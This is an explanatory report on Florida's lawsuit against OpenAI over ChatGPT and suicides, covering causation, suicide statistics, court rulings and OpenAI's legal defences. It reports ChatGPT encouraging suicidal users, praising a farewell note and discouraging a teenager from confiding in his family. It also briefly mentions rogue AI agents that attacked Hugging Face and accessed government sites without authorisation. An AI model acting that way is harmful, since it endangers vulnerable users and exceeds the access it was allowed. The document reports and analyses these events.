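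Like Florida, Iowa also relies on private plaintiffs. Its petition cites a suit by parents who say ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and another by parents whose teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Nine states have now made similar accusations, but some of these come from the same few families and eight of the complaints share text, so they don't amount to nine independent investigations reaching the same result.

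OpenAI again pointed to its protections for children. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. The figures help in judging ordinary use, but they don't rule out serious danger to a small number of users. The Raines say Adam used it for hours each day.

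OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." The states may have less bargaining power against OpenAI than they had against Meta. Forty-two attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. Eight sued OpenAI in October, and seven of them are Republicans, like Uthmeier.

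California sued OpenAI in November over a different danger, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to contain experimental AI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Like Florida's suit, it uses unfair-competition and nuisance law, so rulings on those theories could interest Florida's lawyers.

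## Can it be shown that ChatGPT caused these deaths, or a wave of them?

A chat log can prove that ChatGPT gave a suicidal person a harmful reply. With other evidence, it could persuade a jury that the reply contributed to that person's death. A chat log cannot show that ChatGPT has raised the number of suicides, and so far there is no good evidence that it has.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
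|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave harmful replies | Complete transcripts, and a standard for what counts as harmful |
| The replies contributed to a particular death | Transcripts, medical records, messages to other people and relatives' testimony, which together suggest that the person would probably have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently |
| Suicides have risen because of ChatGPT | A rise in the suicide rate that is larger where people use chatbots more and that other changes do not explain |

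The first claim is the easiest to prove, although experts do not always agree on what a good reply is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the clinicians who graded replies from the company's models agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. There is room to argue over a borderline reply, but much less over one that praises a suicidal man's farewell note.

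### Has there been a wave of suicides?

Florida's complaint does not use the word "wave" or give a number or rate of suicides in the state. The closest it comes is "several deaths in Florida" in paragraph 269, a phrase that covers violence as well as self-harm.

The annual number of US suicides has barely changed since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025, though the 2025 figure may rise as late records arrive. The highest total on record was 49,476 in 2022, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026), but ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, too late to explain the peak.

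The figures for young people are more worrying, but the trend began before chatbots. KFF puts the 2024 suicide rate at 5.7 per 100,000 for adolescents and 15.7 for people aged 18 to 25, the latter up 17% from 2014. Irsay Institute's *Suicide Patterns Repeat Over Decades, but the Crisis Grows Among Youth* (2026) describes a sharp and persistent rise among people under 35, using data that end before ChatGPT's release. But the rate among people aged 15 to 34 fell from 15.9 to 15.2 per 100,000 between 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT was gaining users, according to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention.

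Data on suicide attempts run to the end of 2025. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, uses records from 3,184 American medical facilities. The table shows suspected attempts per 10,000 emergency visits of any kind.

| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and under | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12–17 | 99.6 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| 18–25 | 33.6 | 32.7 | 33.7 |
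| 26–34 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 55–64 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 65 and over | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| All ages | 16.6 | 15.3 | 15.5 |

The 2025 rise among 12- to 17-year-olds is weak evidence of a chatbot effect. The group's monthly average of suspected attempts rose by only about 2%, from 3,225 to 3,295. The proportion of its emergency visits that involved suspected attempts increased mostly because its visits for all reasons fell by about 5%. Over the whole period, the largest percentage increases were among people aged 55 and over, which fits poorly with Florida's emphasis on young users. Singichetti and colleagues write that suicide attempts have no single cause. They suggest that the pandemic's effects on adolescents and bereavement among older adults may have contributed to the changes, and they do not discuss chatbots.

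National totals would not reveal a small effect. If suicides were independent events, chance alone would typically move a yearly total of 48,800 up or down by about 220. The deaths in the families' lawsuits are far too few to stand out from that variation, so a flat national total does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to some or all of them.

Research on the 988 crisis line shows what better evidence might look like. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* describes a study that compared states and found that suicide deaths fell most where use of the line had grown most. The article cautions that the hotline alone may not explain the drop. Researchers could make a similar comparison for chatbots if companies released usage figures by state. They would have to separate the effect of chatbots from that of 988, because the line opened in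 July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Zuromski and colleagues found that by August 2026 no study had even followed young chatbot users over time, which would be simpler.

### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

Many people use ChatGPT, and some of them would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. The Florida Department of Health's *Suicide Deaths and Intentional Self-Harm Injuries* gives figures by age for 2023, the year before GPT-4o was released, so they are a reasonable baseline. The last column shows each rate applied to a million people.

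| Age | Suicides in Florida, 2023 | Rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths a year per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 28 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 15–19 | 92 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 20–24 | 172 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 25–34 | 499 | 17.4 | 174 |
| 35–44 | 510 | 17.9 | 179 |
| 45–54 | 544 | 19.6 | 196 |
| 55–64 | 670 | 22.0 | 220 |
| 65–74 | 509 | 19.2 | 192 |
| 75 and over | 534 | 24.0 | 240 |
| Total | 3,558 | 17.5 | 175 |

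In paragraph 22 of the complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT has "millions of users" in Florida. Taking that to mean at least two million:

2,000,000 users × 17.5 deaths per 100,000 people = 350 deaths a year

Even if ChatGPT were harmless, about 350 Floridians who use it would therefore die by suicide each year, almost one a day. If every user were aged 20 to 24, the number would be 250. Both estimates assume that users die by suicide at the same rate as other Floridians their age, which nobody has established.

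Altman has made a similar calculation for the whole world. According to Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*, he started from about 15,000 suicides a week, assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500. This is a rough guess at how many users die by suicide each week for any reason, though some people have treated it as a count of deaths that ChatGPT caused.

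A lawyer could therefore find dozens of people who used ChatGPT before killing themselves, but this would not show that it harmed any of them. Real harm could also easily go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by 2% among those two million users, seven more people would die each year, while chance alone would typically move Florida's yearly total by about 60.

### What OpenAI's 0.15% estimate measures

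In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

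Both estimates cover only what users write, not attempts, deaths or ChatGPT's replies. They also do not show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal or whether people who are already suicidal turn to it. The same person may be counted in many weeks, so multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give the number of people in a year.

OpenAI says the figures are initial and such conversations are hard to detect. It has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. When a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more people without it than with it. The weekly estimate counts explicit indicators, so it also leaves out users who only hint at their plans.

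Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) were still citing the estimate more than a year later, in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* in November 2026. OpenAI has warned that its later measurements may not be directly comparable, so a different percentage in future would not necessarily mean that users had changed.

The estimate is most useful as a measure of scale. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to a hypothetical 1% of those 1.2 million people, 12,000 people a week would receive one. OpenAI has not published the real rate for this group. The company released the estimate after all four people in Florida's complaint had died, so it does not show what OpenAI knew beforehand.

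### Research on harm and benefit

Several research teams have collected reports of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 95 accounts from people who said a chatbot had damaged their mental health and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Four described a suicide. The researchers could not verify the accounts and had recruited people who wanted to report harm. They call their results an early signal that does not show what caused the harm or how common it is.

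Press coverage has similar limits. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 news articles and found that they described only 36 separate cases, so counting articles would make the problem look about twice as large. Most of these reports also rest on journalism rather than clinical records, according to the review.

Surveys of the wider population cannot show whether AI makes people feel worse or people use it more because they already feel bad. HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms* describes a survey of more than 20,000 American adults, in which daily AI users had modestly more symptoms of depression than non-users. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, which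 supports the second explanation, though both could be true of the same person.

Some people say a chatbot helped them during a crisis. In a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, and Replika is a different product from ChatGPT. But such accounts of help deserve the same weight as unverified reports of harm, and counting only the harmful cases will overestimate the danger.

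Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving professional care. The respondents' most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people. Psychologists regard the belief that one is a burden as a contributor to suicidal desire. A chatbot may give such people somewhere to talk, or make it easier for them to keep avoiding the people around them.

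Survey respondents with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported benefits, but those who had been suicidal in the past year described more replies that facilitated harm and more reliance on AI. If this holds more widely, an average across all users would hide the danger to the people most at risk. The survey cannot show that chatbots caused anyone's suicidal thoughts, and it excluded people who had never used AI for support.

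Participants also ranked honesty above warmth, a preference that a chatbot that tends to agree with its users serves poorly. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to alert others in a crisis. Such alerts might therefore deter some of the people they are meant to protect, although people's survey preferences may not reflect what would keep them safe.

In a lawsuit over one death, OpenAI could not excuse a harmful reply by showing that ChatGPT had helped someone else. But benefits to other users matter to Florida's unfairness and design-defect claims. Good evidence that ChatGPT helps many suicidal people would strengthen OpenAI's defense against those claims, unless Florida could show that a safer design would have kept the same benefits.

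### What a chat log can prove about one death

A person's use of ChatGPT before dying by suicide could be a coincidence. That explanation is much less plausible when a transcript shows that the person hesitated, ChatGPT argued against the hesitation, and the person then went ahead.

For that reason, the moments when users expressed doubt are probably the most important evidence in the families' cases. Adam Raine wrote that he wanted someone to stop him, and ChatGPT discouraged the step that might have alerted his family. Zane Shamblin mentioned his brother's graduation, and ChatGPT reassured him about missing it. A jury could infer that a different answer might have changed what each of them did. The inference is weaker where someone had already decided and ChatGPT approved, though approval can still make a person more committed to a decision.

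What a family must prove also depends on how ChatGPT contributed. If it gave practical information, investigators can check whether the person used it and whether he already had it from another source. If it discouraged him from confiding in his family, the question is whether they would otherwise have learned of the danger and been able to help. Encouragement is the hardest to assess, because there is no direct record of how much a sentence influenced someone.

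A transcript also omits most of a person's life. Medical records, messages to friends, internet searches and conversations with other chatbots could change how it reads. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and Shamblin's worries about work are possible causes, but they do not rule out ChatGPT's influence. A death can have several causes, and a person with a long history of suicidal thoughts may be especially easy to influence. Experts would have to judge whether the person would probably have survived the crisis if ChatGPT had answered safely.

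Courts have accepted that words can help cause a suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The judge gave particular weight to the moment when he had stopped and she told him to continue. He had attempted suicide before, but the judge still found that she caused his death. The case does not settle whether a company is responsible for its chatbot's words, because Carter was a person who understood what she was doing.

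### When the law blames someone else for a suicide

To win a negligence or product-liability claim, a plaintiff must prove both factual and proximate cause. In Florida, that means showing that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, and that harm of that general kind was foreseeable.

Suicide complicates legal causation because the person who died carried out the final act. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate suicide as an intervening act that breaks the chain between someone else's carelessness and the death. But a hospital or jail can be liable if it fails to take reasonable care of a person in its custody whom it knows to be suicidal. A defendant can also be liable for causing a mental illness that leaves someone unable to resist the impulse to die. And some courts do not treat suicide as breaking the chain when it is the danger the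 defendant had a duty to guard against.

California, where the families are suing, has a further exception for intentional harm. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court held that someone who deliberately causes serious mental distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in a suicide, even if the person could have resisted the impulse. The families would struggle to use this rule unless they could show that OpenAI meant to cause distress and was not merely careless.

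Florida courts usually begin by asking whether the defendant owed the dead person a duty. Nobody is generally liable for another person's suicide without a specific duty of care, which courts have most often found where the defendant had custody or control. The Florida Supreme Court took a less restrictive approach to a doctor in *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016). A patient had told his office that she had stopped taking her antidepressant and did not feel right, and she died by suicide the next day. The court held that the doctor had no duty to prevent her suicide but still had to treat her with reasonable care. It left a jury to decide, as a question of proximate cause, whether her death was a foreseeable result of poor treatment.

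In *Wyke v. Polk County School Board* (1997), a federal appeals court applying Florida law upheld a jury's finding that a school board was negligent because staff had not told a 13-year-old boy's family about his two suicide attempts at school. The boy later died at home. The accusation that OpenAI failed to alert anyone about Joshua Enneking is similar, but a school supervises children and deals with their parents, whereas Enneking was an adult using a commercial service.

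OpenAI can argue that it is neither a doctor nor a school and has no control over its users. Florida's best answer is its allegation that ChatGPT made the danger worse, which goes beyond failing to prevent a death. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that someone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk generally has a duty to reduce that risk or take precautions against it. Under this argument, Florida would not need to show that OpenAI had custody of anyone but would still have to prove that ChatGPT's replies increased the danger.

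Foreseeability is easier to argue for Enneking and Shamblin, who told ChatGPT what they intended, than for Stein-Erik Soelberg, who is not alleged to have done so. Even for Enneking and Shamblin, the state would have to explain why telling a chatbot should count as warning the company, or show that OpenAI should have expected such conversations in general.

The Florida Attorney General's Office addresses none of this in its complaint. It asserts proximate cause in paragraphs 247, 257, 273 and 287 without explaining why a user's suicide would not break the chain of causation. Those paragraphs concern harm to Florida, its citizens or its general public, so of the four suicides, only Enneking's clearly fits them.

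Florida also has a criminal statute that makes deliberately assisting a suicide manslaughter. The state does not cite it in the complaint, and it would be hard to apply because prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company meant to assist. A chatbot's replies alone would not prove that.

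## What legal defences does OpenAI have, and what have the courts decided so far?

By late September 2026 the courts had decided only that Florida's case would be heard in the state court in Highlands County, where Uthmeier had filed it. OpenAI's reported filings up to then were about which court should hear the case and did not address whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. The best guide to its defences is what it has argued in other lawsuits, especially the federal suits over the Florida State University shooting.

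### Ten weeks in federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, a step called removal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. A defendant may do this if the plaintiff could have sued in federal court originally. Companies often rely on the rule that federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen under that rule. OpenAI therefore needed the case to raise a question of federal law, and Florida had sued only under state law.

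OpenAI argued that Count IV, on children's data, was a federal matter because it relies on the notice and consent rules of a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It argued that a federal court could therefore also hear the rest of the case, and that applying COPPA to AI services raised a novel question.

On 10 July the state asked Judge Aileen Cannon, in Fort Pierce, to send the case back to state court (remand). It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to the Mealey's article *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* adds that the state described COPPA as one of several theories behind its consumer-protection claims. The state also wanted OpenAI to pay the legal costs it incurred because of the move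 to federal court.

Cannon agreed to send the case back to state court, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September. She ruled that a state consumer-protection claim did not give her jurisdiction merely because it rested on a violation of federal law. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of negligence claims that borrowed a federal labelling standard in *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986).

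She also rejected complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which courts treat a state claim as federal from the start because federal law fully controls the subject. OpenAI can still make the more ordinary argument in state court that COPPA overrides Count IV. It generally cannot appeal the remand, because federal law bars appeals from most orders that send a case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction.

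None of this concerned the suicide allegations. Count IV does not mention suicide or self-harm, and all four people whose suicides the state describes were older than 13. The remand matters to those allegations mainly because a Florida state judge will now interpret the Florida law that applies to them, and Florida's appeal courts can correct that judge's interpretation.

### The request for a temporary injunction

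On 28 September the state asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would restrain OpenAI while the case is pending. The state wants the injunction to cover Altman too, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The table lists the restrictions that *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes and how they relate to the deaths in the complaint.

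| What the state wants the court to order | Connection to the suicides |
|---|---|
| No new AI models without independent safety guardrails | Weak. The lawsuits over the four deaths concern an existing model, GPT-4o |
| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Would protect a Floridian of Adam Raine's age, but not adults such as Joshua Enneking |
| Limits on ChatGPT's human-like manner, including first-person language | Direct. The state blames this design for users' attachment |
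| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Direct, for the same reason |
| No misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy | Direct for the deception counts |
| No collecting data from under-13s without parental consent and other safeguards | None |

These restrictions would go further than the complaint's request for permanent orders, which did not mention minors' access or first-person language. But none of them would require ChatGPT to end a conversation about suicide or alert anyone to it. A chatbot that avoided the word "I" could still make the false promise of help that Enneking's mother describes.

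The new evidence is mostly about rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It includes the attack on Hugging Face, attempts to hack US government websites and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The state also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

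Walker and Lotz's account of the motion does not mention suicide. The only research on minors it mentions is the 2025 tests of GPT-4o, through Imran Ahmed's "no guardrails" remark about them. The state had already quoted that remark in June, and it is weak support for an urgent order more than a year after the tests.

Florida courts usually grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win, would otherwise suffer irreparable harm and has no adequate alternative, and if the injunction would serve the public interest. They can presume irreparable harm when a public agency sues under a law that authorises injunctions, as FDUTPA does. The state's likelihood of success would then matter most. OpenAI could object that the agent incidents have little to do with the complaint, which is about what ChatGPT told people and what the company told consumers. The attack on Hugging Face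 happened in July, after the state had sued.

The state's lawyers call this a rare case in which the defendants have publicly endorsed the injunction against them, and write that OpenAI has asked the government "to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier dared Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. This argument is politically effective, but a company can support rules for every AI developer without agreeing to a court order against itself alone. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded by calling for industry-wide rules, as the company did again in October. The statement Walker and Lotz quote did not address minors.

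### The closest precedent

The ruling most useful to Florida came from a suicide case in the state. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US District Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead, including negligence, strict product liability and a claim under FDUTPA. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

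Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations were true and ask whether the law would then provide a remedy. She did not decide whether the app caused the boy's death. No jury reached that question either, because the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The judge in Highlands County may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but a federal trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind the state's courts. The products also differ, since Character.AI offered characters for companionship and role-play, while OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant.

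OpenAI has made some of the relevant arguments elsewhere:

| Defence | Where OpenAI has raised it | What it could defeat in Florida's case |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is not a product | The university shooting suits | The two strict-liability counts |
| Its output is protected speech | A university shooting suit, judging by a plaintiff's reply | Claims based on what ChatGPT wrote |
| Section 230 gives immunity | Reportedly, the Raines' suit | Claims based on what ChatGPT wrote |
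| Nuisance law does not cover products | Available to OpenAI in Florida's case | The public nuisance count |
| Altman is not personally answerable in Florida | Available to Altman in Florida's case | The nine counts against him, but only as they apply to him |

### Is ChatGPT a product?

In the university shooting suits, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one," in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Strict liability developed around physical goods such as cars and machinery, and courts have generally refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's answers are closer to the contents of a book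 than to a faulty machine.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expression within it. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages and lacked a way to report problems. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida state judge had also treated a ride-hailing app as a product.

Under that approach, much of the suicide evidence could still support Florida's claims if the state presents it as a design problem. The families allege that ChatGPT did not stop conversations about suicide, that it had no reliable system for passing them to a person, and that its memory feature deepened users' dependence. These allegations concern how the software works. ChatGPT's praise for Zane Shamblin's farewell note is harder to classify because the harm comes from the words, even if training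 made such words more likely.

Florida does not draw this distinction in its strict-liability counts. When it mentions self-harm there, it objects mainly to ChatGPT's "suggestions," which sounds like a complaint about content. Its earlier paragraphs on sycophancy and human-like design give it a better argument. If ChatGPT qualifies as a product, Florida law is fairly favourable to plaintiffs. The state's supreme court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that they need not prove a safer alternative design existed.

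If the state lost this argument, Counts VII and VIII would fail, but the other counts could continue. FDUTPA applies to services as well as goods, and a company can be negligent in providing either. The state would then have to prove negligence, deception or unfairness under those remaining counts.

OpenAI also won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), partly because ChatGPT had warned the user about possible errors. In that case, a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement ChatGPT had made about him. Such warnings would help OpenAI less against Florida, because a parent who reads that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not learn that it might discourage a child from confiding in his family.

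OpenAI's "factual information" argument from the shooting suits also fits the suicides poorly. According to Law360, OpenAI said it was not liable for the criminal use of facts. That could cover some practical answers that ChatGPT gave Adam Raine or Enneking, but it does not cover affection, approval or a promise that help was coming.

### Is ChatGPT's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech and can also limit private lawsuits. OpenAI appears to have relied on it in a suit over a university shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow told the federal court the amendment does not protect the company.

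A chatbot company can claim that its training choices are a form of editing, or that users have a right to receive the answers. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed Character.AI's maker to assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. She left open whether she would reconsider once there was more evidence.

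Higher courts may find that position hard to maintain. If chatbot output were never speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and readers would lose information they are entitled to seek. But OpenAI would have trouble presenting the worst replies as its own message, because no employee chose the words Shamblin received and the company's published rules prohibited encouraging self-harm.

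Even if a court treats the output as speech, some of it may be unprotected. Florida would benefit from separating three kinds of allegation:

- **Encouragement** is where OpenAI's defence is strongest. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a 19-year-old to kill himself. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a criminal law that banned encouraging or advising suicide.
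- **Practical help** has less protection. In the same Minnesota case, the court upheld the ban on assisting suicide, including through words that enable a particular person to do it. The families' allegations about methods and preparations fall closer to this side of the line.
- **Misleading advertising** has none. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it was not, the First Amendment would not protect the statement.

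A court could still distinguish ChatGPT's encouragement from a song's, because Osbourne recorded his music for the public, while ChatGPT was answering one man who had just said he intended to die that night. Massachusetts' highest court rejected a free-speech defence in Michelle Carter's case, which also involved private messages to someone in crisis. But that ruling concerned deliberate pressure, and a court may hesitate to apply it to software.

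The temporary injunction could face more serious free-speech problems than the claims for damages. An order about first-person language would dictate how ChatGPT writes to every user, including people in no danger, and a ban on minors would cut them off from homework help as well as harmful replies. Florida can cite a November 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court allowed it to enforce a law keeping children under 14 off certain social media platforms while a legal challenge continued. But Florida's legislature passed that law, while Uthmeier is asking a single judge to impose a broader age limit on one company.

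### Does section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. If one forum user posts advice on suicide and another follows it, the forum's owner is usually immune. The law overrides conflicting state law, so it can defeat a state's lawsuit as well as a family's. Florida's supreme court read it broadly in *Doe v. America Online* (2001), rejecting negligence claims over material that a subscriber advertised in the company's chat rooms.

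OpenAI reportedly listed section 230 among its defences to the Raines' suit. Its best argument is that others supplied the raw material, because ChatGPT learned from other people's writing and responds to what a user types. But section 230 does not protect a service that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT used details from Shamblin's life to compose sentences that no third party had written. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have both said that it does not cover text a chatbot generates. Their opinion does not bind a court, but it is consistent with the law's wording.

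The makers of Character.AI did not rely on section 230 in the motion that Conway decided, so *Garcia* contains no ruling on it. A First Amendment defence could also weaken one based on section 230, because the more OpenAI insists that ChatGPT's output expresses its own editorial choices, the harder it becomes to attribute that output to someone else. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), which followed a 10-year-old's death. It held that section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech.

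Section 230 may be the weakest of OpenAI's defences to the suicide claims. It is even weaker against the deception counts because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements and safety pages.

### Can nuisance law reach a chatbot?

Public nuisance traditionally covered things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, which interfere with rights everyone shares. States have since used it against makers of tobacco, guns and opioids, with mixed results. Manufacturers object that it lets a government skip the requirements of product-liability law, such as proving a defect. They also say they no longer control a product after selling it.

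The precedent that most threatens Uthmeier's case is *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), in which an appeal court in Miami upheld the dismissal of a county's suit against gun makers, describing it as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. Florida's trial judges, including the one in Highlands County, must follow a ruling by any of the state's district appeal courts unless those courts disagree with one another or the court for their own district has ruled differently. Oklahoma's supreme court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

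Florida can answer that OpenAI never gives up control of ChatGPT. A gun maker cannot alter a weapon after it leaves the shop, but OpenAI generates each ChatGPT reply on computers it controls and can change the model overnight, as it did in April 2025. The difference is real, but it creates a difficulty for Florida elsewhere in the case, because something the maker operates continuously looks more like a service than a product. The state may have to argue that ChatGPT is a product for Counts VII and VIII and an ongoing activity for Count X.

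The state's lawyers have tried to direct the nuisance count at OpenAI's conduct. They want a finding that the company's marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit. They can also cite New Mexico's case against Meta, in which the state won a $567 million order in August 2026 requiring the company to remedy a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, Tom's Hardware reported. New Mexico's law does not bind Florida, but the result shows that at least one court has applied the theory to an online service.

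Suicide is difficult to treat as a nuisance in law. Each death is a private loss, so OpenAI could argue that no shared public right is involved. Florida would need to show a danger to public health across the state. Four deaths are weak evidence of that, especially as only one of the people who died is known to have been a Floridian. Figures on how often ChatGPT gives dangerous replies to people in Florida would be much more useful.

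### Can Florida hold Altman personally responsible?

Altman could argue that a Florida court has no authority over him and, separately, that he is not liable for what OpenAI did. If the court accepted the first argument, it could dismiss him from the case without considering the second.

In paragraphs 18 to 22 of the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's long-arm statute, which lets Florida courts hear claims against outsiders who do certain things in the state. But Florida also has a "corporate shield" rule, under which an executive's work outside the state for a company does not by itself give Florida courts jurisdiction over him personally. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a worker attacked at a 7-Eleven in Florida sued the parent company's president, alleging that he failed to provide adequate security. Florida's supreme court held that the president could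 not be sued in Florida for decisions he had made elsewhere as an executive.

The state's account of Altman is similar, since he was presumably in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, when he made the decisions it blames him for. The court in *Doe* suggested that the shield might not protect an officer who commits fraud or other intentional misconduct. But Florida's lawyers left Altman out of the fraud count, so they would have to rely on the deception and gross-negligence counts.

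A dispute over jurisdiction could also force the state to produce evidence early. If Altman files a sworn statement contradicting the facts on which jurisdiction depends, the state must respond with sworn evidence, and the judge may hold a short hearing. The state cites no source for its allegation that he overruled safety staff, so it might need a witness or documents long before trial. Conway faced a similar dispute over Character.AI's founders and allowed Garcia to gather evidence on jurisdiction.

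If Altman stays in the case, Florida's position is stronger on liability. Executives are responsible for wrongs they commit themselves, even on a company's behalf. In *State v. Beach Boulevard Automotive* (2014), a Florida appeal court held that an individual can be liable under FDUTPA for a company's deceptive practices if he took an active part in them or had some control over them. Altman plainly had some control over OpenAI, but Florida would still have to connect him to specific misleading claims about safety. Evidence of a general reputation for dishonesty would not do that.

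The OpenAI companies could not use the corporate shield, and they sell ChatGPT throughout Florida, but they could still object to claims for harm that happened elsewhere. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear claims by people who had neither bought nor taken the company's drug there. OpenAI could argue that, by the same reasoning, a Florida court cannot award damages for Adam Raine's death in California or Shamblin's in Texas. Florida could still offer both deaths as evidence that ChatGPT was dangerous.
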